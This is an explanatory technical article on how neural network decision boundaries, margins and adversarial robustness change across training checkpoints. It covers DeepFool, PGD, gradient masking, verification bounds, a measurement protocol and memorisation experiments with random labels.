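# How neural network decision boundaries and robustness change during training

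## Decision boundaries, adversarial perturbations and training checkpoints

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its two highest class scores are equal. Crossing the boundary changes the assigned class, for example from "cat" to "dog". For nearly every photograph that an ordinary network classifies correctly, some change, often too small for a person to notice, moves it across the boundary. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and call a classifier robust when only large changes alter its answers.

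Training adjusts a network's weights, its internal numbers, over many thousands of small steps, and this moves the boundary. Since about 2020 researchers have saved copies of networks during training and measured how far the boundary lies from ordinary inputs in each copy. They want to know when a network picks up a property of its data, and whether longer training makes it easier or harder to fool. Published results differ on the second question. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the boundary moves closer to images as training goes on. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, report networks that become harder to fool after their accuracy on new data has levelled off. The two groups measured different quantities, so their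 definitions matter when comparing the results.

### The boundary and the margin

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A 32-by-32 colour image, the size used in the CIFAR-10 dataset, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The image is therefore a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and changing the image moves that point.

The network f gives an input x one raw score, or logit, per class. The logit of class k is f_k(x), and the network's answer is the class with the highest logit. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) both define the boundary between classes k and l as the set of inputs where f_k(x) = f_l(x). This definition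 needs refinement when there are more than two classes. If "cat" and "dog" tie on an image but "truck" scores higher than either, a tiny change to the image leaves the answer at "truck". Mickisch and colleagues therefore count only ties for the highest score. Together, these boundaries determine every answer the network gives, but not how confident it is.

The minimal adversarial perturbation of an input x is the smallest change to x that changes the model's prediction. Its length is the margin, the distance from x to the decision boundary. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) lists three quantities called "margin": a difference between output scores, a distance in input space, and a distance in a hidden layer's space. *MMA Training* (2018) reserves "margin" for the length of the shortest successful perturbation and uses "logit margin" for the gap between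 scores. The distinction matters in practice because the gap between scores can grow tenfold while the distance to the boundary stays the same.

The length of a step depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Brightening all 3,072 values of an image by 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, has ℓ∞ length 0.031 and ℓ2 length 1.74. Changing one value from 0 to 1 has length 1 in both norms. The single-value change is therefore smaller than the brightening in the ℓ2 norm but more than thirty times larger in the ℓ∞ norm, so a margin means little unless its norm is stated.

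### Training, loss and checkpoints

Training a classifier requires a measure of how wrong it is, such as the cross-entropy loss. To compute this loss, researchers first convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the logits and any ties between them, so the decision boundary is the same whether it is defined by logits or probabilities. The cross-entropy loss of an image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of its correct class. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01.

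Gradient descent computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Nearly everybody uses the stochastic version, which estimates this direction from a small random batch of training images at each step. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Loading it restores the classifier as it was at that point, so a researcher can compare where the same images lie relative to the decision boundary at epoch 1 and epoch 100.

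### A linear example

Computing the exact margin of a deep network is impractical, but a linear classifier's margin has a simple formula. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases its method of estimating margins on this linear case. With two classes, the classifier can be written as a single score f(x) = w·x + b, the difference between the two logits, which is positive for the first class. The boundary is where f(x) = 0. The ℓ2 distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the ℓ2 length of w, and the smallest perturbation that reaches it is −f(x)·w / ‖w‖².

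Let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The length of w is 5, so the distance from x to the decision boundary is 20/5 = 4. The minimal perturbation is −(20/25) × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4 and moves x to (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero. Moving any further in that direction changes the predicted class. In the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 20/7, or about 2.86, and the minimal perturbation lowers both coordinates by that amount.

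The distance also depends on which changes are allowed. The boundary is 20/3, or about 6.7, away if only the first coordinate may change, and 5 away if only the second may. Along the direction (−4, 3), which is at right angles to w, the score stays constant, so no step reaches the boundary. These restricted distances are called directional margins. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to w, so a linear classifier can tolerate a lot of random noise even though a much shorter step along w changes its decision. Deep networks also tolerate random noise much larger than the smallest step that changes their decision.

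Multiplying w and b by ten raises the score at x from 20 to 200 and lowers the loss. It also raises the length of w from 5 to 50, so the distance from x to the boundary is still 200/50 = 4, and the boundary has not moved. The boundary can also move without changing the loss at x, as the last row shows.

| w | b | Score at (3, 4) | Loss at (3, 4) | ℓ2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
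| (3, 4) | −5 | 20 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| (30, 40) | −50 | 200 | about 10⁻⁸⁷ | 4 |
| (6, 8) | −30 | 20 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 |

The losses in the table are all tiny because x lies so deep inside its class. The effect is easier to see at a point nearer the line. At (1, 1), the original classifier has a score of 2, a confidence of 88% and a loss of 0.13. After the multiplication, the confidence exceeds 99.9999% and the loss is practically zero, but the distance to the line is still 0.4.

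This also applies to curved boundaries. Almost all deep classifiers end in a linear layer, and multiplying that layer's weights and biases by ten multiplies every logit by ten. The top logits still tie at the same inputs, so the boundary doesn't move, but the loss falls on every image the network already classifies correctly. Once the network classifies all its training images correctly, gradient descent can always lower the loss further just by enlarging the weights. A loss curve doesn't show whether the boundary is moving, because the loss can fall when the boundary is fixed or stay flat while it moves.

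Accuracy is also a poor guide to how decision boundaries change. Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, trained a small network with two hidden layers on 240 points in the plane, which formed three well-separated clusters, and held back 30% of the points for validation. They trained for 3,000 epochs with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Validation accuracy stayed near 100% throughout, even though the boundaries changed from nearly straight lines to curves that closely followed each cluster by epochs 150 to 250. This can happen easily in such a simple setting because a boundary can move a long way through the empty space between clusters without crossing any validation points.

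### Two meanings of robustness

Two common measures summarize the margins of many images in one number. The first is the average distance to the boundary. The second is adversarial accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker can make any change up to a fixed size ε. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, points out that the average distance is a property of the classifier alone, whereas adversarial accuracy also depends on the strength of the attacker, which is what matters for security.

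The two can move in opposite directions. Here are made-up distances for five images, all correctly classified, at two checkpoints of the same network.

| | Distances of the five images | Average distance | Adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Adversarial accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7 | 100% | 0% |
| Later checkpoint | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.5, 2.1 | 0.9 | 40% | 40% |

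Between the checkpoints, the average distance rises from 0.7 to 0.9, but adversarial accuracy at ε = 0.5 falls from 100% to 40%. At ε = 1, adversarial accuracy would have risen too. The boundary has moved closer to three images and farther from two, and a single number cannot describe both changes.

Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend plotting the whole distribution instead. Their robustness curve gives, for each ε, the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong either unchanged or after some change of size at most ε. Adversarial accuracy at ε is one minus the curve's height at ε. The average distance is the area above the curve if misclassified inputs count as having distance zero. Not everyone follows that convention. If a researcher averages the actual distances of all inputs, a confident mistake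 far from the boundary raises the average even though it counts as a failure at every ε.

The ranking of real networks can also reverse as ε grows, as it did for the invented checkpoints. Risse and colleagues compared small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. One was trained on perturbed images (adversarial training), and another was trained with a loss function designed for robustness. At ε = 1/255, the adversarially trained network had 62% adversarial accuracy and the other had 57%. At 4/255 the order reversed, with 32% and 43%, and at 8/255 the figures were 8% and 27%. These accuracies are upper limits because attacks miss some adversarial inputs. The same group examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results at only one ε.

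Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distance by the length of the image before averaging. Their 2015 estimate for GoogLeNet, a large network for classifying photographs, was 0.0019, so a change of about 0.19% of the image's length was enough, on average, to alter the answer. For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the estimate was 0.2, about a hundred times larger. Robustness figures from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, and a trend within one training run is safer to interpret.

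### Where the idea of tracking perturbations came from

In early 2020, Mickisch and colleagues computed average margins after every epoch and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet analysed how the margin changes during training. Later that year, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argued for the method in general terms in a review, noting that some researchers had recently begun to use it.

The reviewers note that a deep network has millions of weights, that nobody can write down the regions it assigns to each class, and that theory offers little help in following it through training. Random two-dimensional slices through input space also reveal little, because in most of them the boundary lies far from the image. By contrast, a minimal adversarial perturbation ends at the nearest point of the boundary and, in the ℓ2 norm, is roughly perpendicular to the boundary there, so it gives both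 a distance and an orientation. Approximate versions are also easy to compute. The reviewers argue that adversarial perturbations are more than stray defects, because they occur in almost every application of deep learning, often fool other networks trained on the same data, and have much in common across images. The reviewers think this suggests that perturbations reflect the information a network uses to classify. Recomputing them during training should therefore show how the boundary near an image is changing and give some indication of which properties of the data the network has come to use.

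The geometric part of this argument holds as long as the attack comes close to the true minimum. The claim about what a network has learned is an inference, and the 2020 evidence for it was indirect. The review relies mainly on experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues in *Hold me tight!*, who altered the training images and examined how the boundary responded, rather than following one ordinary run from start to finish. The reviewers also noted that most of the geometric findings came from images. They left open whether ℓ2 or ℓ∞ distance means much elsewhere, such as among the vectors a language model uses to represent words.

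## How the boundary is measured at each checkpoint

Deep networks have no simple formula for the margin, so researchers use an adversarial attack to search for a small change to the input that flips the network's answer, and they take the length of the shortest one they find as their estimate. The accuracy of a curve of margin against training time therefore depends on the attack, and an attack that works well at epoch 1 may work badly at epoch 100.

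### DeepFool step by step

Mickisch and colleagues measured margins with DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built on the linear formula. A smooth function is almost linear near any input, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point. It then finds the exact nearest point on the approximation's decision boundary, moves there and repeats.

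Let c be the class that the network assigns to the original image. One round, starting from the current point x_i, goes as follows.

1. For every other class k, compute the gap between the logits, g_k = f_k(x_i) − f_c(x_i), and the gradient of that gap, v_k = ∇f_k(x_i) − ∇f_c(x_i). The gradient lists how fast the gap changes as each pixel value changes.
2. In the linear approximation, the boundary with class k lies at an ℓ2 distance of |g_k| / ‖v_k‖. Choose the class m for which this distance is smallest.
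3. Step onto that boundary: x_{i+1} = x_i + (|g_m| / ‖v_m‖²) v_m.
4. Stop if the network's answer has changed. Otherwise, begin another round from x_{i+1}.

The sum of the steps is the estimated minimal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen it by 2% because the last step often lands on the boundary instead of beyond it. For the ℓ∞ norm, the distance in the second step becomes |g_k| / ‖v_k‖₁, where ‖v_k‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. The third step then changes every pixel value by that distance, up or down according to the sign of the corresponding component.

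DeepFool finds the exact distance in one round on a linear classifier, and it usually needed fewer than three rounds on the networks of 2015. However, it isn't guaranteed to find the minimum distance when the boundary is curved. Suppose the score is f(x) = 1 − x₁²/4 − x₂², which is positive inside an ellipse four units wide and two high, and the search starts at x = (1, 0). The score there is 0.75 and the gradient is (−0.5, 0), so DeepFool steps 1.5 units to the right, to (2.5, 0). The predicted class changes there, so the search ends with an estimate of 1.5. The boundary along that line is only 1 unit away, at (2, 0), and the nearest boundary points are 0.82 units away in different directions, at (1.33, ±0.75). A search back along the line would correct the overshoot but not the direction.

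### Fixed-size attacks and minimal-distance attacks

To measure adversarial accuracy, researchers only have to search within a fixed size ε. The usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, takes a small step that raises the loss, and pulls the image back whenever it strays further than ε from the original. In the ℓ∞ norm each step is

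x_{i+1} = Π(x_i + α · sign(∇_x L(x_i))),

where L is the loss, α is the step size and Π limits every pixel value to within ε of its original value. After a fixed number of steps, the researcher checks whether the answer has changed. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, runs a set of four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one minimises distance, and one is a random search that uses no gradients.

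A fixed-size attack can also estimate an image's margin if the researcher repeats it with different values of ε to find the smallest that changes the prediction. Using one ε for all images gives a much cruder estimate. In 2015, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack, which they ran with the smallest ε that changed the prediction for 90% of the images. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average relative perturbation was 0.12 with the single-step method and 0.023 with DeepFool. Part of this fivefold difference arises because an ε large enough for the hardest images is larger than necessary for the rest.

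The minimal-distance attack in AutoAttack is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB). Like DeepFool, it repeatedly projects onto a linearised boundary, but it biases each step back towards the original image, so it can find a closer adversarial input than the first one it reaches. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, found that FAB, given enough iterations, reliably reaches locally closest boundary points. Such a point is closer to the image than the boundary points around it, but another part of the boundary may be closer still. Penalty methods minimise the length of the perturbation plus a penalty for leaving the classification unchanged. They tend to find shorter perturbations than DeepFool but need far more computation.

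### Upper bounds, lower bounds and verification

If a change to an input flips the network's prediction, the decision boundary is no further from that input than the length of the change. A shorter change might also flip it, so attacks give only an upper bound on the distance, just as they do on adversarial accuracy.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, give an idea of how loose DeepFool's bound can be. They ran DeepFool, a penalty method and the Decoupling Direction and Norm attack on four networks, and used the shortest perturbation found for each image as the reference. The averages below cover correctly classified test images fairly close to the boundary.

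| Dataset | Images | DeepFool, average ℓ2 distance | Shortest found, average ℓ2 distance | DeepFool's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8,775 | 1.526 | 1.172 | 30% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 6,038 | 0.318 | 0.255 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 5,424 | 0.346 | 0.283 | 22% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5,485 | 1.516 | 1.204 | 26% |

The reference distances are also upper bounds, so the real excess may be larger. The penalty method that produced them needed about 50,000 passes through the network per image on CIFAR-10, while DeepFool needed about three per class.

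A lower bound requires a proof that no change of length up to ε flips the answer, which verification programs try to find. Most work on networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For these networks the exact problem is NP-complete, so every known method that solves all cases can become impractically slow as the network grows. Faster programs calculate a range for every neuron's output over all permitted changes, then check whether another class could overtake the correct one. The proof succeeds if none could, but otherwise the result is inconclusive because the ranges may be too wide. Brau and colleagues note that most such methods work only on fairly small networks.

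Lower bounds would be especially useful for comparing checkpoints. Suppose a proof shows that no change shorter than 0.10 can flip the classification of an image at epoch 20, and an attack flips it with a change of 0.08 at epoch 60. The boundary must then have moved closer to that image. If the 0.10 had also come from an attack, the boundary might not have moved, because the earlier attack could have missed a shorter change.

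Brau and colleagues offer something between an attack and a proof. From the image, they follow the gradient of the score in a straight line and find the first point where the line crosses the boundary, at a distance t. They prove that around any sufficiently smooth boundary there is a zone in which the true distance d satisfies

t/ρ < d ≤ t.

The theorem holds for any ρ between √2 and 2, but the zone where it applies depends on ρ. The recommended value is 1.461. With that value and t = 1, the range in the ellipse example is 0.68 to 1, which contains the true distance of 0.82. The theorem doesn't guarantee this result, because it covers only points close enough to the boundary to have a single nearest boundary point, and (1, 0) has two. For this ellipse, the formula for a guaranteed zone gives a width of less than 0.07.

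Nobody can compute the width of the zone for a real network, so Brau and colleagues estimated it from test images. On CIFAR-10 the estimate was 0.13, which covered 852 of the 5,424 images in the table. Attacks confined to lengths below t/ρ never succeeded inside the estimated zone on the digit and traffic-sign networks, but they succeeded on a few images on the other two. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurate the estimated width is. Because the width depends on the network, anyone applying the method to a training run would have to estimate it again at every checkpoint.

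### Gradient masking and growing logits

Nearly all of these attacks follow gradients. Gradient masking occurs when an attack receives no useful gradient even though adversarial inputs lie nearby. The attack then fails or moves in an unhelpful direction, so the boundary looks further away than it is. Rounding a network's inputs can mask gradients, for instance, because the output stays constant under most tiny input changes and jumps when a rounded value changes. Ordinary training can also mask gradients by making the logits large.

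Scaling up a linear classifier's weights and bias can make PGD fail without moving the boundary. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input equals the gradient of the score, apart from its sign, multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. For the classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the score at (3, 4) is 20 and that probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The gradient is tiny, but PGD uses only its direction, which is toward the boundary. Since the boundary is 4 units away, PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 5 succeeds. Multiplying w and b by ten leaves the boundary in place but reduces the probability of the wrong class to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD never moves. Adversarial accuracy on this image rises from 0% to 100%, although the classifier's predictions are the same for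 every input.

Complete failure of this kind requires a gap between logits of more than about 100, but the attack's direction becomes distorted once the gap passes about 17. At that point, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the part of the gradient that comes from the correct class's logit disappears. To avoid this, one of the PGD versions in AutoAttack uses a loss that divides the differences between logits by the spread among the largest ones, so multiplying every logit by ten doesn't change the loss.

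Such scaling also leaves DeepFool's result unchanged when it works on logits, because |g_m| and v_m both grow tenfold and the step (|g_m| / ‖v_m‖²) v_m stays the same. The result does change if DeepFool linearises probabilities instead. For a two-class linear classifier, the estimated distance is then sinh(|f|) / ‖w‖ rather than |f| / ‖w‖, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine, which grows exponentially. At the point (1, 1), where the true distance is 0.4, the estimate is 0.73. Multiplying the logits by ten raises it to nearly five million. Mickisch and colleagues describe DeepFool in terms of class probabilities. If their code followed that description literally, the overestimate would have grown as the network became more confident, so it could not explain the falling margins they reported.

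An attack that always overestimates the distance to the boundary by 25% would still show the correct trend across checkpoints, but an error that changes during training adds a false trend. An ordinary network's logits usually keep growing after it has fitted its training data. If an attack works less well when logits are large, it will overestimate distances more at later checkpoints, and the network will appear to become more robust.

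Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave an early example of a misleading robustness trend in 2015. They continued training a CIFAR-10 network on images generated by the fast gradient sign method, and measured its robustness after each extra epoch with both that method and DeepFool. Measured with DeepFool, the network became less robust in the first extra epoch. The fast gradient sign method, a cruder measure, did not detect this loss and overestimated the effect of the extra training.

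### How a weight update moves the boundary

Comparing the distance to the boundary at two checkpoints shows how far the boundary has moved, but not why. Xu and colleagues derived a formula for how fast the boundary moves at any moment of training. Let φ be the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit, so that φ is positive where the network is right and zero on the boundary. Let θ be all the weights, x̂ the boundary point nearest to the image x, and R the ℓ2 distance from x to x̂.

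The derivation combines two facts about x̂. It stays on the boundary as the weights change, so φ(x̂, θ) remains zero, and its rate of change must be zero too:

∇_x φ · dx̂/dt + ∇_θ φ · dθ/dt = 0.

And because x̂ is the nearest boundary point, the line from x to x̂ meets the boundary at a right angle. It therefore runs exactly opposite to ∇_x φ, which points towards the inside of the correct class. The distance grows only as fast as x̂ moves along that line:

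dR/dt = −(∇_x φ · dx̂/dt) / ‖∇_x φ‖.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives the speed,

dR/dt = (∇_θ φ · dθ/dt) / ‖∇_x φ‖,

with everything evaluated at x̂. The numerator is the rate at which the update raises the correct class's lead at the boundary point, and the denominator is the steepness of that lead in input space. A given change in the logits moves the boundary further where the lead is shallow. For ℓ∞ distances the same formula holds with ‖∇_x φ‖₁ as the denominator.

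The linear classifier provides a check on the formula. If b changes from −5 to −10 and w stays fixed, the lead falls by 5 everywhere. Its steepness is ‖w‖ = 5, so the formula predicts that the distance from (3, 4) to the boundary will change by −5/5 = −1, from 4 to 3. Direct calculation gives the same distance, since the new score is 25 − 10 = 15 and 15/5 = 3. In the ℓ∞ norm, the distance changes by −5/7, from 20/7 to 15/7.

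The formula also shows why scaling all the weights does not move the boundary. Scaling changes φ in proportion to its current value, which is zero at x̂, so the speed is zero. The loss on an image depends on φ at that image, but the position of the boundary depends on φ at x̂, so an update that lowers the loss can still bring the boundary closer to the image. Each update comes from a batch of many images, so the boundary near one image moves partly in response to the others.

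The formula has three limits. First, the lead must be differentiable at x̂, and in a ReLU network it isn't where linear regions meet. Second, the formula gives the speed at an instant, but two checkpoints may be thousands of updates apart, so a researcher would have to add up many small movements or measure again. Third, x̂ must move smoothly. If one part of the boundary retreats while another advances, the nearest point can jump from one to the other. In the ellipse example, the slightest asymmetry in an update determines which of the two nearest points becomes the closer one, and the direction to the boundary can swing by more than 130 degrees while the distance barely changes. Part of the boundary may also vanish, for example when a small "truck" region inside the "cat" region shrinks to nothing. The distance then jumps, and the speed has no finite value. Xu and colleagues point out that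 their formula still applies to a locally closest point, which is usually the best an attack can find, as long as the result is taken to describe only that part of the boundary.

### Many nearby directions

The nearest boundary point gives little information about the boundary around it, so Paiton and colleagues examined a wider area. For each image, they searched for 50 perturbations, starting with the shortest they could find and then repeatedly adding the shortest they could find at right angles to all the earlier ones. All perturbed images had to keep their pixel values between 0 and 1. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each with and without adversarial training.

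With a linear classifier, the search would soon stop finding perturbations, because a step at right angles to w never reaches the boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes has one boundary between the image's class and each of the other nine, so the search could find at most nine perturbations. Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image, so the boundaries around these images must be curved.

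The later perturbations were only moderately longer than the first. For the ordinary ResNet-50, the group's reported accuracies imply that an ℓ2 change of at most 0.25 flipped 98 of the 100 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. At 0.5, each of the first ten directions flipped every image. At 0.1, the counts were 46 and 12, so the order of the directions still matters for very small changes. Distances were much larger for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, where a change of 0.5 flipped 28 images along the first direction and 4 along the tenth.

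Paiton and colleagues also searched for the boundary between these directions, along 100 random directions drawn from the subspace spanned by the first n perturbations. The distance to the boundary grew steadily with n, but less than proportionally, and most of the growth came in the first few dimensions. For some images, the boundary was considerably further away between the chosen directions than along them. Many samples reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values. The group excluded these, which left as few as 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network.

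The group measured how the boundary bends by computing its principal curvatures. At a point on the boundary, the curvature in a given direction along the surface is one divided by the radius of the best-fitting circle in that direction. The principal curvatures are the largest of these values, then the largest among the directions perpendicular to that one, and so on. For a unit vector u along the surface, the curvature is, up to a sign, uᵀHu / ‖∇φ‖, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of φ. At the right-hand tip of the ellipse, (2, 0), this gives 2/1 = 2, so the best-fitting circle has a radius of 0.5. If the boundary curves around an image with a radius smaller than the image's distance to that boundary point, some nearby boundary point is closer. The tip is a distance of 1 from (1, 0), so it can't be the nearest boundary point.

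The decision boundary of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces with sharp joints, so its curvature is zero or undefined. Paiton and colleagues therefore measured curvature in networks with a smooth activation function. At every boundary point they measured, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent more within the subspaces of short perturbations than within random subspaces, and adversarial training flattened it.

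These measurements come from finished networks, so they don't show whether an image already has 50 short perpendicular perturbations after one epoch or gains them gradually. They still affect how to interpret a single nearest boundary point. The distance to that point is fairly reliable, because the next few directions give similar lengths. Its direction is fragile, because a small update can change which of the many similar-length perturbations is shortest. The perturbation found at the next checkpoint may then look quite different even though the boundary has hardly moved. A claim that a network has begun to use a new feature therefore needs evidence from several perturbations, or from margins inside subspaces fixed in advance, such as bands of spatial frequency.

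### A protocol for comparing checkpoints

The following steps guard against the errors described above.

1. Choose the probe images before training, balance them across classes, and use the same ones at every checkpoint. Mickisch and colleagues used 1,000 training and 1,000 test images. Save the distance for each image, not only the average. Margins vary greatly between images, and comparing each image with itself removes that variation.

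2. Decide in advance how to treat misclassified images. Dropping them at each checkpoint changes the sample as accuracy rises. Suppose that eight of ten images are correct, each 1.0 from the boundary, and that the other two later become correct at a distance of 0.1. The average over correct images falls from 1.0 to 0.82, although the boundary is no closer to the original eight. Such cases are likely, because Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lie closer to the boundary on average. One solution is to give misclassified images negative distances and to plot a separate curve for images that are correct at every checkpoint.

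3. Fix the input scale and the network's mode. If the preprocessing divides pixel values by 0.25, all distances become four times as large, so convert them back to the original scale. Use the network in evaluation mode throughout. Batch normalisation, a common type of layer, rescales signals with the statistics of the current batch during training and with stored averages afterwards, so the same weights produce two different boundaries. Xu and colleagues replaced these layers for that reason. State whether perturbed images must have valid pixel values, since that requirement can only increase the distance. Simply cutting off invalid values afterwards also changes a perturbation's direction. When Paiton and colleagues checked an earlier method that did this on 100 MNIST images, not one pair of supposedly perpendicular perturbations was still exactly perpendicular.

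4. Run the attack on logits and record its settings. For DeepFool, the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists the number of classes to test, the stopping rule and the maximum number of iterations. Identical settings don't ensure identical accuracy, so at several checkpoints, early and late, raise the number of iterations until the distances stop falling.

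5. Use several attacks and keep the shortest successful perturbation for each image. A reasonable set is DeepFool, FAB or a penalty method, and one attack without gradients. Try the perturbations found at neighbouring checkpoints as well. If one of them flips the answer, it is a valid upper bound for this checkpoint too, however it arose. Then search back along the line to the original image for the exact crossing. Where every attack fails, report how many images this affects. Mickisch and colleagues added random noise to such images and tried again, which is sound if the final length includes the noise.

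6. Test for masking directly. Multiply the weights and biases of the last layer by ten at one checkpoint and repeat the measurement. The boundary hasn't moved, so any change in the results comes from the attack. It is also a warning sign if some images survive no matter how large ε becomes, as happened to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with the fast gradient sign method on some datasets.

7. Repeat the whole training run with several random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the images. Paiton and colleagues trained MNIST networks with five seeds and found that the length of an image's perturbations varied less between seeds than between images. That result covers only finished networks on an easy dataset. Midway through training, two runs may reach the same stage at different epochs, and averaging their curves by epoch can then blur a sudden change into a gradual one,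 so plot the individual runs too.

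## Real labels and random labels: the boundary during memorisation

A large enough network can learn labels that have nothing to do with its images, but only by memorising them. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks that fitted random labels perfectly without much more training time. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) built on that experiment and compared the decision boundaries of networks trained on real and on random data to study how memorisation affects the boundary.

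### The critical sample ratio

An image x is a critical sample if the network gives a different answer somewhere in a small box around it. That means there is a point x̂ with

argmax_i f_i(x) ≠ argmax_j f_j(x̂) and ‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ r,

where r is the box radius. The critical sample ratio is the share of critical samples in a set of images, or equivalently the share of images whose ℓ∞ margin is at most r. It resembles adversarial accuracy at ε = r, but it ignores the true label. A misclassified image far from the boundary counts against adversarial accuracy but isn't critical. The ratio therefore still makes sense for random labels, where no answer is right.

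A trend measured at one radius can reverse at another, as with adversarial accuracy, but Arpit and colleagues tried several radii and reached the same conclusions with each.

They used the ratio to estimate how complex the learned function is, because many images will lie near a boundary if boundaries are dense among the images. The ratio is only a rough guide, since one straight boundary that passes within r of every image gives 100%, while a boundary that winds around every image at slightly more than r gives 0%.

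To find critical samples, the team added random noise to the fast gradient sign method and called the result Langevin adversarial sample search. The search starts at the image and repeats three steps.

1. Change each pixel value by α times the sign of the gradient of a class output f_k, plus β times a random number from the standard normal distribution. Arpit and colleagues set α to 0.25 and β to 0.2.
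2. If any pixel value is now more than r from its original value, move it back to a distance of exactly r.
3. Stop if the network's answer has changed. Otherwise repeat, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The published algorithm does not define the class k, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose a definition. The algorithm also takes the gradient at the original image in every round, so only the noise varies the search, and they would have to decide whether to keep it that way.

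The noise is meant to counter gradient masking, which *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) also reports for the fast gradient sign method at points far from the boundary. The noisy search can still miss critical samples, so the measured ratio is a lower limit.

The radius was 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Taken literally, that is about 0.0012 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 27 times smaller than 8/255. It is also less than one brightness step, so an ordinary image file could not store the altered images. At this radius, only images almost on the boundary count towards the ratio.

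### Results with real and random data

Arpit and colleagues trained networks on real data, on real images with random labels, and on Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the real images. For MNIST they used fully connected ReLU networks with two layers of 4,096 neurons, trained for 1,000 epochs by stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. For CIFAR-10 they used a small convolutional network, trained with momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate that started at 0.01 and halved every 15 epochs. They also trained networks on data that was only partly corrupted, from 20% to 80%.

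*The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) points out that these experiments used no data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring images during training. The networks therefore saw the same pixels every epoch. With augmentation, a network would have to give the same random label to many variants of an image, which would probably require a larger region with that label around the image.

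On CIFAR-10, the critical sample ratio of validation images rose gradually and then levelled off in all three conditions. It was higher with random labels or random inputs than with real data. *Deep Nets Don’t Learn via Memorization*, a poster by the same team (Krueger, Ballas and colleagues), adds that the ratio rose very quickly with random inputs. With random labels it rose later but reached almost the same level. The team plotted the ratios but gave no values in the text.

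On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, corrupting more of the data led to a higher ratio and lower validation accuracy. When the labels were corrupted, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels. It then declined as the network fitted the wrong labels, and the ratio rose steeply.

On training images, by contrast, the ratio rose and then fell. Arpit and colleagues attributed the fall to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps pushing training images away from the boundary after the network classifies them correctly. Gradient masking could also cause the fall as the logits grow, and the experiment did not separate the two causes. Masking would lower the ratio late in training, so it cannot explain the rise on validation images. But it could explain part of the difference between conditions if networks trained on real labels were more confident about validation images.

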